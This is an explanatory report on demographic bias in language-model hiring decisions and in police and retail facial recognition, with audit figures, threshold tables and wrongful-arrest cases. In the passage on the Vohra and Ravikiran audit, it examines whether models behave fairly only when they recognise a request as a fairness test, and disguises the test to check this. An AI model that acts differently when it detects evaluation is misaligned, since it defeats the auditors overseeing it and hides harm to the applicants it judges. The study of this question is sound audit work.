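The same model can favour women on one question and men on another. Gerszberg and colleagues asked their seven models separately whether to hire a candidate, how qualified the person was, and how much to pay. The models mostly rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. Across all industries combined, the pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar. An auditor who tested only hiring decisions would have concluded that these models favour women.

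Keita and colleagues studied salaries in more detail. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher average estimates than the female versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Assigning the fairness-trained role did not consistently narrow the gap. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more from model to model.

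These percentages could reflect the wording of the résumés as well as the names. The male and female versions used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and different phrases about leadership. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each identity header (name, title and pronouns) with each style of wording. The table gives the change in estimated salary for four of the models in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

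| Model | Male header instead of female | Male-coded wording instead of female-coded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The header raised the estimate in three of the four models. In the role of senior expert, it raised the estimate only in Llama, by 1.99%. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total.

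The effect of the header is the clearer evidence of bias because the rest of the application was identical. The effect of the wording is harder to judge because some of the male phrases, such as "senior manager", could reasonably suggest a more senior job. But if women describe themselves or are described by others in less assertive language, a model that rewards assertive language will still disadvantage them. Most of the models are also old, and newer ones might produce a different gap. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 before Keita and colleagues could include it in the experiment on wording.

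### An audit that found no reliable bias

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field, the researchers put 40 names on 12 profiles and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. They planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups. At the usual 5% level, about two of those would look significant by chance, so they corrected for this, and none of the 36 was significant. Black applicants' job ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was too uncertain to count as a finding.

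The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any other factor. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same task was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to show that order matters more than race. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models. Names associated with different races, ethnic groups and Indian castes made little or no difference, but when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose.

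A model might also treat applicants equally only when a request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran listed one résumé under four names associated with different races, all five models ranked the four candidates equally every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks to résumés that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The otherwise identical text may be enough to explain the ties.

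The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. Only 2% of responses now included an unprompted remark that the request was a fairness test, and the researchers still detected no racial gap. If recognition of the test had been concealing a large bias in rankings, the disguised test should have revealed it. Recognition may matter more in other settings. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, Lukk (2026) found gaps several times larger when a test about charitable aid was disguised.

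### Why the experiments disagree

The evidence is strongest for context and task, because researchers varied each while keeping the models and résumés the same. Karvonen and Marks produced a gap by adding a company description. Gerszberg and colleagues reversed a gap by asking about pay instead of hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their requests short, so their results do not contradict the finding that a longer, more realistic request can introduce bias.

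The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran both tested a Chinese model, Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged the results of five models, and a gap of that size in one of them would change the average by only about 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. An employer normally uses one model, so the result for that model matters more than the average.

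Combining groups can hide differences in the same way. When An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones, as Keita and colleagues note. An audit that reported race and sex separately could miss a disadvantage that affects only Black men. Results can also depend on which cue signals an applicant's group, since a name, a college and a writing style can affect the same model differently.

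A model's generation probably explains part of the disagreement, but it is the hardest factor to isolate because newer models also differ from older ones in size, developer and training, and researchers have asked them different questions.

### What a null result can rule out

A finding of no significant bias rules out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error rules out an average gap of more than about half a percentage point across their five models. That is well below the 2.1-point gap in the audit of American companies, but a half-point gap would still mean 500 fewer interviews for every 100,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group.

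They also tested their method by planting a bias in rankings of emergency patients. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish the smaller gap from zero. With additional data, they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as the biggest ranking gap in Lukk's research on charitable aid, but they could not rule out a penalty that large for loans or emergency care.

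Comparing names can reveal disparate treatment but not disparate impact, so even a perfectly precise comparison would not show that a model is fair to real applicants.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared selection rates for about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, after removing names and other personal details. They counted a candidate as selected if the model's score was at or above its median. GPT-4o selected almost identical shares of men and women, but it selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, compared with 65.9% of Black and 59.3% of Native American candidates. Because names had been removed, they cannot have caused these differences, which may reflect proxies for race, real differences in qualifications, or both. The researchers reported much smaller racial differences for hiring software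 sold by their employer, Eightfold, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison.

A comparison between two groups can also miss a penalty that affects both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. If the reduction were equal for every group, comparing the groups would show no gap.

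### Do people follow a biased recommendation?

Employers often leave the final decision to a person, and Workday cites this in its defence. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Roy and colleagues note that in a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. People without AI advice chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, so the bias came from the recommendations.

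The 90% figure is a maximum, so the influence may usually be weaker. It still seriously weakens the argument that human review makes a biased model harmless. An audit of the software alone also does not measure the final effect on applicants, because that depends on how often recruiters accept the software's advice.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared recruiters searching on their own, automated matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than those of the software alone, and the lists became fairer when people deliberated more. Recruiters who search for themselves have to form their own view of the candidates, which may explain why they did better than people who were shown an AI's choice.

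## How unequal are the errors of facial recognition?

The errors range from very unequal to not measurably unequal, depending on the software, its threshold and the photographs. At one threshold, the software that British police use to search their national database wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of test searches for white people and 5.5% of those for Black people. Its intended replacement made no errors on the same photographs at a well-chosen threshold. Software can also correctly recognise some groups more often than others. Essex Police paused its use of facial recognition cameras on streets in 2025 after a study found they were better at recognising Black people than others.

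### How software compares two faces

A face recognition program uses a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred. During training, developers give the network many photographs of the same people and adjust it until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The numbers may not match anything a person would notice, such as the width of a nose.

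The program then calculates how similar two lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(**a**, **b**) = (**a**·**b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose each list had only two numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the first pair counts as a match and the second does not. Each company uses its own scale, so a threshold of 55 in one product can't be compared with a threshold of 0.8 in another.

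Programs that analyse faces do different jobs. Gender classification guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, without trying to establish who it is. Verification checks whether a face matches one claimed identity. Identification searches a gallery of stored photographs for a match to an unknown face, called the probe. The British government's *Snapshot paper facial recognition technology* gives examples of the last two: unlocking a device is verification, and scanning a group of people for anyone on a watchlist is identification.

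For verification, the main measure of wrong matches is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. For identification, it is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return a candidate. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right photograph.

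### Why large galleries produce false candidates

One search of a gallery involves as many comparisons as there are photographs in it, and each is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. The table applies this to two invented groups, one with a false match rate of one in a million and the other with a rate ten times as high.

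| Photographs in the gallery | FPIR when *f* is 1 in a million | FPIR when *f* is 10 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 1,800 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 18,000 | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| 180,000 | 16.5% | 83.5% |

A passport gate makes only one comparison, so hardly anyone in either group would notice an error. In a gallery of 180,000, most searches for someone from the second group would produce a false candidate. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but real ones are not, because some faces resemble many others.

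If the operator sets no threshold, the program returns the closest faces in its gallery, up to a fixed number. Every search for a person who is not in the gallery then produces a list of innocent people.

### Gender Shades and the first large tests of matching

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii guess the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. Policing Insight, a trade publication, cites what appears to be this roughly fortyfold difference as a finding about the accuracy of facial recognition. But the study did not test whether the programs could match faces. A program may mistake a woman for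 a man and still recognise her in another photograph, or get her gender right and confuse her with someone else. *Gender Shades* is good evidence that companies were selling face software that worked badly for darker-skinned women, but it does not show how often a police search picks out the wrong person.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face-matching algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from the databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. According to the announcement reposted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex* (2019), most of the algorithms showed what NIST called demographic differentials, meaning that their ability to match two images of the same person varied between groups.

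NIST found that rates of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often differed by a factor of less than 3. False matches were generally more common for women than for men, and for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. These gaps varied by algorithm, and some algorithms had almost none.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasises that most of these rates were low. Some verification algorithms had false match rates for East African faces 100 times the baseline, but outside Somalia nearly every comparison between countries gave a rate below 1%. On American police photographs, only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, but its point is fair for a phone or a passport gate.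 It is much weaker for police searches, where even a rate below 1% can be far too high. At a false match rate of 1%, searching a gallery of 180,000 would produce about 1,800 false candidates.

NIST still tracks the differences. Its *FRTE Demographics* includes a summary table for verification algorithms, last updated in March 2025, that covers missed and false matches by age, sex and race.

More recent tests still find a gap in false matches in current systems. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) includes a test of one system on real photographs. The false match rate was 2.5 times the median group's for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, 1.0 times for Black faces and 0.3 times for white faces. Women's rate was 2.5 times men's. Seven systems with openly available code had smaller gaps, and their highest group rate was 2.8 to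 3.6 times the lowest.

The same paper measured errors in likelihood ratios, which forensic examiners may calculate from similarity scores. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a score would be if the two images showed the same person than if they showed different people. When the researchers used one conversion from score to ratio for everyone, the ratios were too high for Indian and Black faces and too low for white ones, which would overstate the evidence against an Indian or Black defendant in court. The mismatch between groups was a factor of roughly 6 to 15 on one collection of photographs, depending on the system, but only about 2 on another.

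### The software behind the Police National Database

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, reports a test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. Specially trained operators in every British police force use this software to search the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's work and released it on 4 December 2025.

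The laboratory's test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, with some police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture it had added to the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture was not there. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it was almost equally accurate for everyone.

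Differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. The table shows the TPIR for all volunteers and the FPIR for several groups.

| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
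| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The 5.5% rate for Black people at a threshold of 0.80 is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Women as a whole had a higher rate than men, 3.8% compared with 1.5%, but the gap varied by race. White women's rate was only 0.1%, and Asian women's was lower than Asian men's, although that difference could be due to chance.

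The exact ratios are less reliable than the pattern. The test included 60 Black women, so the margin of error for their rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The rate for white people is so low that one more false match would have roughly doubled it. But at 0.80 the differences by race were far too large to be due to chance, and the groups rank in the same order at 0.75 and 0.70.

A strict threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives but revealed a gap in correct matches. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. The rates at lower thresholds also matter in practice, because British police adopted a stricter threshold for the national database and then reversed the decision.

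A false positive puts the people whose photographs are in the gallery at risk, because one of them may become a suspect. Most false candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe, so who ends up on the list depends on whom the police are searching for as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who the false candidates would be if probes had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. White men made up about 69% of those arrested, but would be only 29% of the false candidates ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of those arrested and would be 27% of these false candidates, while Black women made up 1% of those arrested and would be 9% of the false candidates.

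Some of that imbalance comes from the evenly divided gallery, which does not resemble a real police database. Even with no threshold, Asian men would be 19% of the false candidates. A threshold made the list more unequal, but it reduced the number of false candidates in every group because most searches for absent people returned nobody.

### An error-free result on the same photographs

The Home Office plans to use an algorithm from the French company Idemia in a new national face-matching service. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, while the highest for two different people was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gives every group a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0%, so the test shows no disparity between groups at those thresholds.

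Gaps reappeared when the laboratory chose thresholds outside that range, but they were smaller than Cognitec's. With Idemia's threshold set so that 2.0% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a match, the FPIR was 1.5% for white people and 2.4% for both Asian and Black people. It was highest for Black women, at 3.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant. At a much stricter setting, the system found 95% of the people in the gallery, but it missed more Black people than white people and more women than men.

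A single number can summarise such gaps. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, which applies one threshold to everyone and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient. For *D* groups with error rates *x*₁ to *x*_D and an average rate of *x̄*, the coefficient is

*G* = *D*/(*D* − 1) × (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*D*²*x̄*)

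*G* is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one group suffers errors. Cognitec's rates at 0.80 were 0.04, 4.0 and 5.5, with an average of 3.18. The differences between the rates are 3.96, 1.5 and 5.46, which add up to 10.92. The formula counts each pair twice, so *G* = 3/2 × 21.84/(18 × 3.18) ≈ 0.57. Idemia's three rates give about 0.14.

The coefficient measures only relative inequality. If the police lowered Cognitec's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, the coefficient would fall from 0.57 to 0.37 and the software would seem fairer. But searches for Black people who are not in the database would produce a false candidate 51% of the time, up from 5.5%.

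Idemia's perfect result also comes from good photographs. The faces were large and in focus, and the researchers had retaken many blurred pictures. Real probes include stills from security cameras, which lower the scores of true matches and could make the two ranges overlap. The test shows that a better algorithm can eliminate the disparity on clear images of these 401 people, a considerable improvement on Cognitec, but it doesn't show how Idemia would perform on poor images.

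### Live cameras and the Essex pause

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software, which Essex Police uses, on video from London and Cardiff in which the same volunteers walked past police cameras. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers' passes when they were on the watchlist. With 180,000 faces on the list and the volunteers left off it, the software falsely matched 0.17% of their passes (the false positive identification rate, or FPIR). That is roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons.

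Police watchlists are much smaller than the full list used in the test, so the researchers scaled the false alert rate down in proportion. They expected one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by with 18,000 faces on the list, and one for every 57,000 with 1,800. The size of the list also changed their verdict on fairness. At a threshold of 50, the false positive identification rate with the full list was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people. With a list of 18,000, that implies one false alert for every 375 Black women. This breaches British police guidance of fewer than one in 1,000, and the researchers judged the system inequitable. With a list of 1,800, the rate would be about one in 3,700, which they judged equitable because the effect on people would be small, although the relative gap was the same.

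At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts and again called the system equitable. This is weak evidence of equality because only three volunteers, none of them white, triggered any false alerts. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven alerts, setting off the system on about half of her ten walks. A different group of 60 Black women might have included nobody like her, or several. If a difference is treated as acceptable because it is not statistically significant, a system can pass a small test more easily than a large one.

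#### What the Cambridge study found

Essex Police also commissioned a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised men more often than women. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that Black participants were 27% more likely than others to be correctly identified.

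This disparity affects people who are on the police watchlist. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if Black. If Black and white suspects were equally common on the watchlist and passed the cameras equally often, the police would arrest more of the Black suspects. Someone might reply that the police are entitled to arrest any wanted person, and that the fault lies in failing to identify the others. Watchlists also include missing and vulnerable people, who benefit from being found.

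The study recorded few false matches, but these were also uneven. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were Black. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six cases are too few to estimate the size of any gap, but the disparity is in the same direction as in the laboratory's results at lower thresholds.

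Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This is defensible for the laboratory's test at a threshold of 55, but the statement leaves out the significant gap at 50 and the Cambridge researchers' comment that the racial pattern was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

#### Choosing a threshold after two different results

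The laboratory's test found a similar pattern, correctly identifying 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the difference was not significant. Nobody has fully explained why 89% of people were recognised in one study and about half in the other. The laboratory had asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras, which probably helped. The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the police to bring the two teams together to find an explanation and not to ignore either result.

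The studies also led to different advice. The Cambridge report suggested a threshold below 55, according to Essex Police. That would let the system recognise more people from every group and might narrow the gap in correct identifications. But the laboratory found that Black women received the most false alerts at lower thresholds, so reducing one disparity could increase the other. The government's chief scientific adviser for policing, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 without exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. The force kept the threshold at 55, asked Corsight to improve the software, and resumed using the system in April 2026.

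Corsight has since announced that the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. A rate of one false alert in 57,000 would have produced about six, so false alerts are evidently rare in practice. These results do not measure the disparity that caused the pause, because the police do not know how many wanted people walked past unrecognised and do not normally record the race of the people on their watchlists.

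### Why the errors differ

Applying the same threshold to groups with different score distributions produces unequal errors. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites Howard and colleagues, who found such differences between demographic groups. These differences can take two forms, which the British tests help to distinguish.

The software may give one group higher scores for both true and false pairs. That group then gets more correct matches and more false matches, which is roughly what happened to Black people in the Corsight test. Or the scores of true and false pairs may be closer together in one group, so its members get more misses at a strict threshold and more false matches at a lenient one. Cognitec's results for Black people fit this pattern. The software is then worse at telling members of the group apart, and moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error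 for the other.

#### Similarity within groups

Facial recognition software usually rates two women of the same age and ethnicity as more alike than a woman and a man. A test that pairs people at random therefore includes many easy comparisons, which make an algorithm seem more accurate than it would be among similar people. *Demographic effects on estimates of automatic face recognition performance* describes a test of an algorithm that combined three leading entries from a US government competition. The algorithm's measured accuracy changed when the researchers compared people only with others of the same race or sex, as did the similarity threshold needed to keep false matches to one in 1,000.

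The gallery's composition matters for the same reason. If it contains many young Black women, a search for another young Black woman is more likely to turn up someone who closely resembles her, even if the algorithm tells people apart equally well in every group. The laboratory's gallery had equal numbers of people from each combination of race and sex, so uneven numbers cannot explain the gaps the laboratory found between those groups.

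#### Training images

Face-matching software, like the smile detector, may have been trained on too few pictures of some groups. The most suggestive evidence comes from NIST's 2019 tests, in which some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the large gap in false matches between Asian and white faces that was common in algorithms developed elsewhere. Their developers probably trained them on more Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the training data, so this is an inference from where the companies were based.

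Wilding and Booth mention the opposite possibility for Essex, that Corsight's developers overtrained the software on Black faces. That could explain why it recognised Black men so well. It fits less easily with the false alerts for Black women, since training on more faces from a group should normally make the software better at telling its members apart.

#### Image quality

Poor images can make existing gaps worse, but they do not seem to create most of them. The laboratory found large differences with Cognitec on clear photographs. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* reports that degrading the images to security-camera quality changed the ratio between the worst-off and best-off groups only slightly in the seven open systems, from 2.8–3.6 to 3.2–3.9.

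*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tested facial recognition on photographs compressed to about a kilobyte. The same groups remained hardest to recognise, but the gap between groups grew, slightly with some file formats and severely with JPEG 2000. The damage was mostly in missed matches. The gap in false matches between ethnic groups was 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points with or without compression.

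Bad photographs also cause errors that have no obvious connection with race. Essex Police attributed its four false alerts before the pause to poor-quality images on the watchlist, and the software now rejects any face smaller than 100 pixels.

### Have better algorithms closed the gap?

The best algorithms have nearly eliminated the differences in error rates between groups when the photographs are good. The tests of Cognitec's and Idemia's software used the same volunteers and almost the same gallery, so the difference in their results must come from the software. Greater accuracy reduces the possible disparity because there are fewer errors. When an algorithm separates the scores of true and false pairs more widely, a wider range of thresholds also works for every group.

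A high overall accuracy figure is not enough to show that this has happened. Policing Insight cites the laboratory's data as showing that police search software returns the correct identity in 99% of cases, and adds that people make errors in up to a third of comparisons on standard face-matching tests. But Cognitec's TPIR was also 99.0% at the threshold where one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the gallery produced a false candidate. A figure for how often the software finds the right person does not measure how often it returns someone else when that person is not in the gallery.

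A better algorithm helps only the people who are searched with it. In November 2026, eleven months after the Home Office released the Idemia results, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm for searching stored photographs was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors also found officers submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The laboratory had left blurred pictures out of its tests on stored photographs, and few of its probe images had a second face in the background.

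## What happens when police and shops act on a false face match?

Innocent people have gone to jail, and shop staff have followed, searched or ejected customers who had done nothing wrong. By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represents some of those arrested, knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Face-matching software only suggests who someone might be, so in every case a person also had to accept the suggestion.

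### From a poor image to an arrest

Police often start a facial recognition search with a still from a security camera. The software returns a list of similar faces, and someone has to decide whether any of them is the right person. In Britain, a trained operator reviews the list and the investigating officer then makes a separate assessment, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Officers are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. In the United States, that evidence is often a photo line-up, in which a witness looks for the culprit among pictures of the suspect and several other people.

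All of these checks failed in the case of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. After a man stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, police searched a state database using a poor-quality still from the shop's video. The software returned Williams's driving licence photograph as a possible match. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but not seen the theft itself, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They told him the arrest rested solely on the facial recognition line-up, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

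The contractor had only compared a photograph with the video, as the software had already done, so her choice was not a second piece of evidence. A real eyewitness can also pick the wrong person, because the software has searched a huge database for someone who resembles the culprit, while the other people in the line-up usually look less like him. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A guilty suspect is then eight times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, a guilty suspect is only 1.3 times as likely to be picked. Line-ups of this kind contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. In other cases, the only check was an officer's own comparison of the two pictures.

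Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000. Its police also agreed not to arrest anyone or hold a line-up based on a face match alone.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Investigators in Fargo used facial recognition, which suggested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. They held no line-up. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was looking after four young children, and she faced eight felony charges.

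Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She went free on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was more than 1,200 miles away during the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills from jail.

In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. Her lawsuit alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman in the video. It also alleges that he concealed that the match came from the photograph on the fake card, not the security footage. If the match did come from the card, even a correct one might have identified the wrong person, because the photograph on a forged card may not show the person carrying it. TechSpot reports further allegations that police in neighbouring West Fargo had considered the match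 too weak to support charges, and that Fargo's police had no policy or training on facial recognition. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

### The Kentucky ruling

A written policy does not help if an officer ignores it. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, treats a face match only as a lead, according to Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against one of its detectives, Ryan Kilmer.

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence. Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through the software, which returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. According to the lawsuit, as reported in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and Kilmer made no further check. The two candidates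 should have been a warning, since at least one had to be wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Kilmer had obtained a warrant, but Meredith saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained it if he had fully explained how he had identified Osorio.

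Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He argued that qualified immunity protected him because Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, which is usually required to hold an American official personally liable. Meredith decided that the immunity did not protect Kilmer at this stage. As in *Mobley v. Workday*, the ruling lets a claim go ahead without deciding whether the allegations are true. It does not bind other courts, but people in Osorio's position can cite it as precedent.

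### Why the counts differ

Published counts of American wrongful arrests have risen unevenly:

| Date of count | Wrongful arrests | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least 7 | ACLU |
| January 2025 | At least 8 | The Washington Post |
| August 2025 | 10 | Biometric Update |
| March 2026 | At least 9 | Federation of American Scientists (FAS) |
| June 2026 | 15 | ACLU |

New cases account for some of the increase, but they cannot explain why FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure than a count made seven months earlier. The organisations may require different levels of proof or know of different cases. Police also sometimes dispute that a case belongs on the list. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reports that New York's police deny having made any false arrests based on face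 matches, while the public defenders at Legal Aid cite a man who spent a month in detention in 2022.

The latest count may already be out of date. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) describes the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville. The arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter.

All of these figures are minimums. The Washington Post found that police departments had not told some defendants that facial recognition played a part in their arrest, according to the AI Incident Database. Defendants who do not know about the search cannot challenge it, and innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail may never be counted. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) also attributes the gap in knowledge to weak disclosure rules.

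### What the arrests can show about race

Nine of the ten people in Biometric Update's 2025 count were Black, as are most of the people on the ACLU's list. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says the ACLU links this pattern to bias in the algorithms. The fifteenth person on the ACLU's list, Robert Dillon, is white. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in Florida arrested him over an attempt to lure a child from a McDonald's, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time.

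It is impossible to tell from this pattern how much of the disparity comes from the software without knowing whom the police were searching for. A department that searches mostly for Black suspects will mostly falsely match Black people, even if its software is equally accurate for everyone. Three of the early cases, those of Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, came from Detroit, where about three-quarters of residents are Black.

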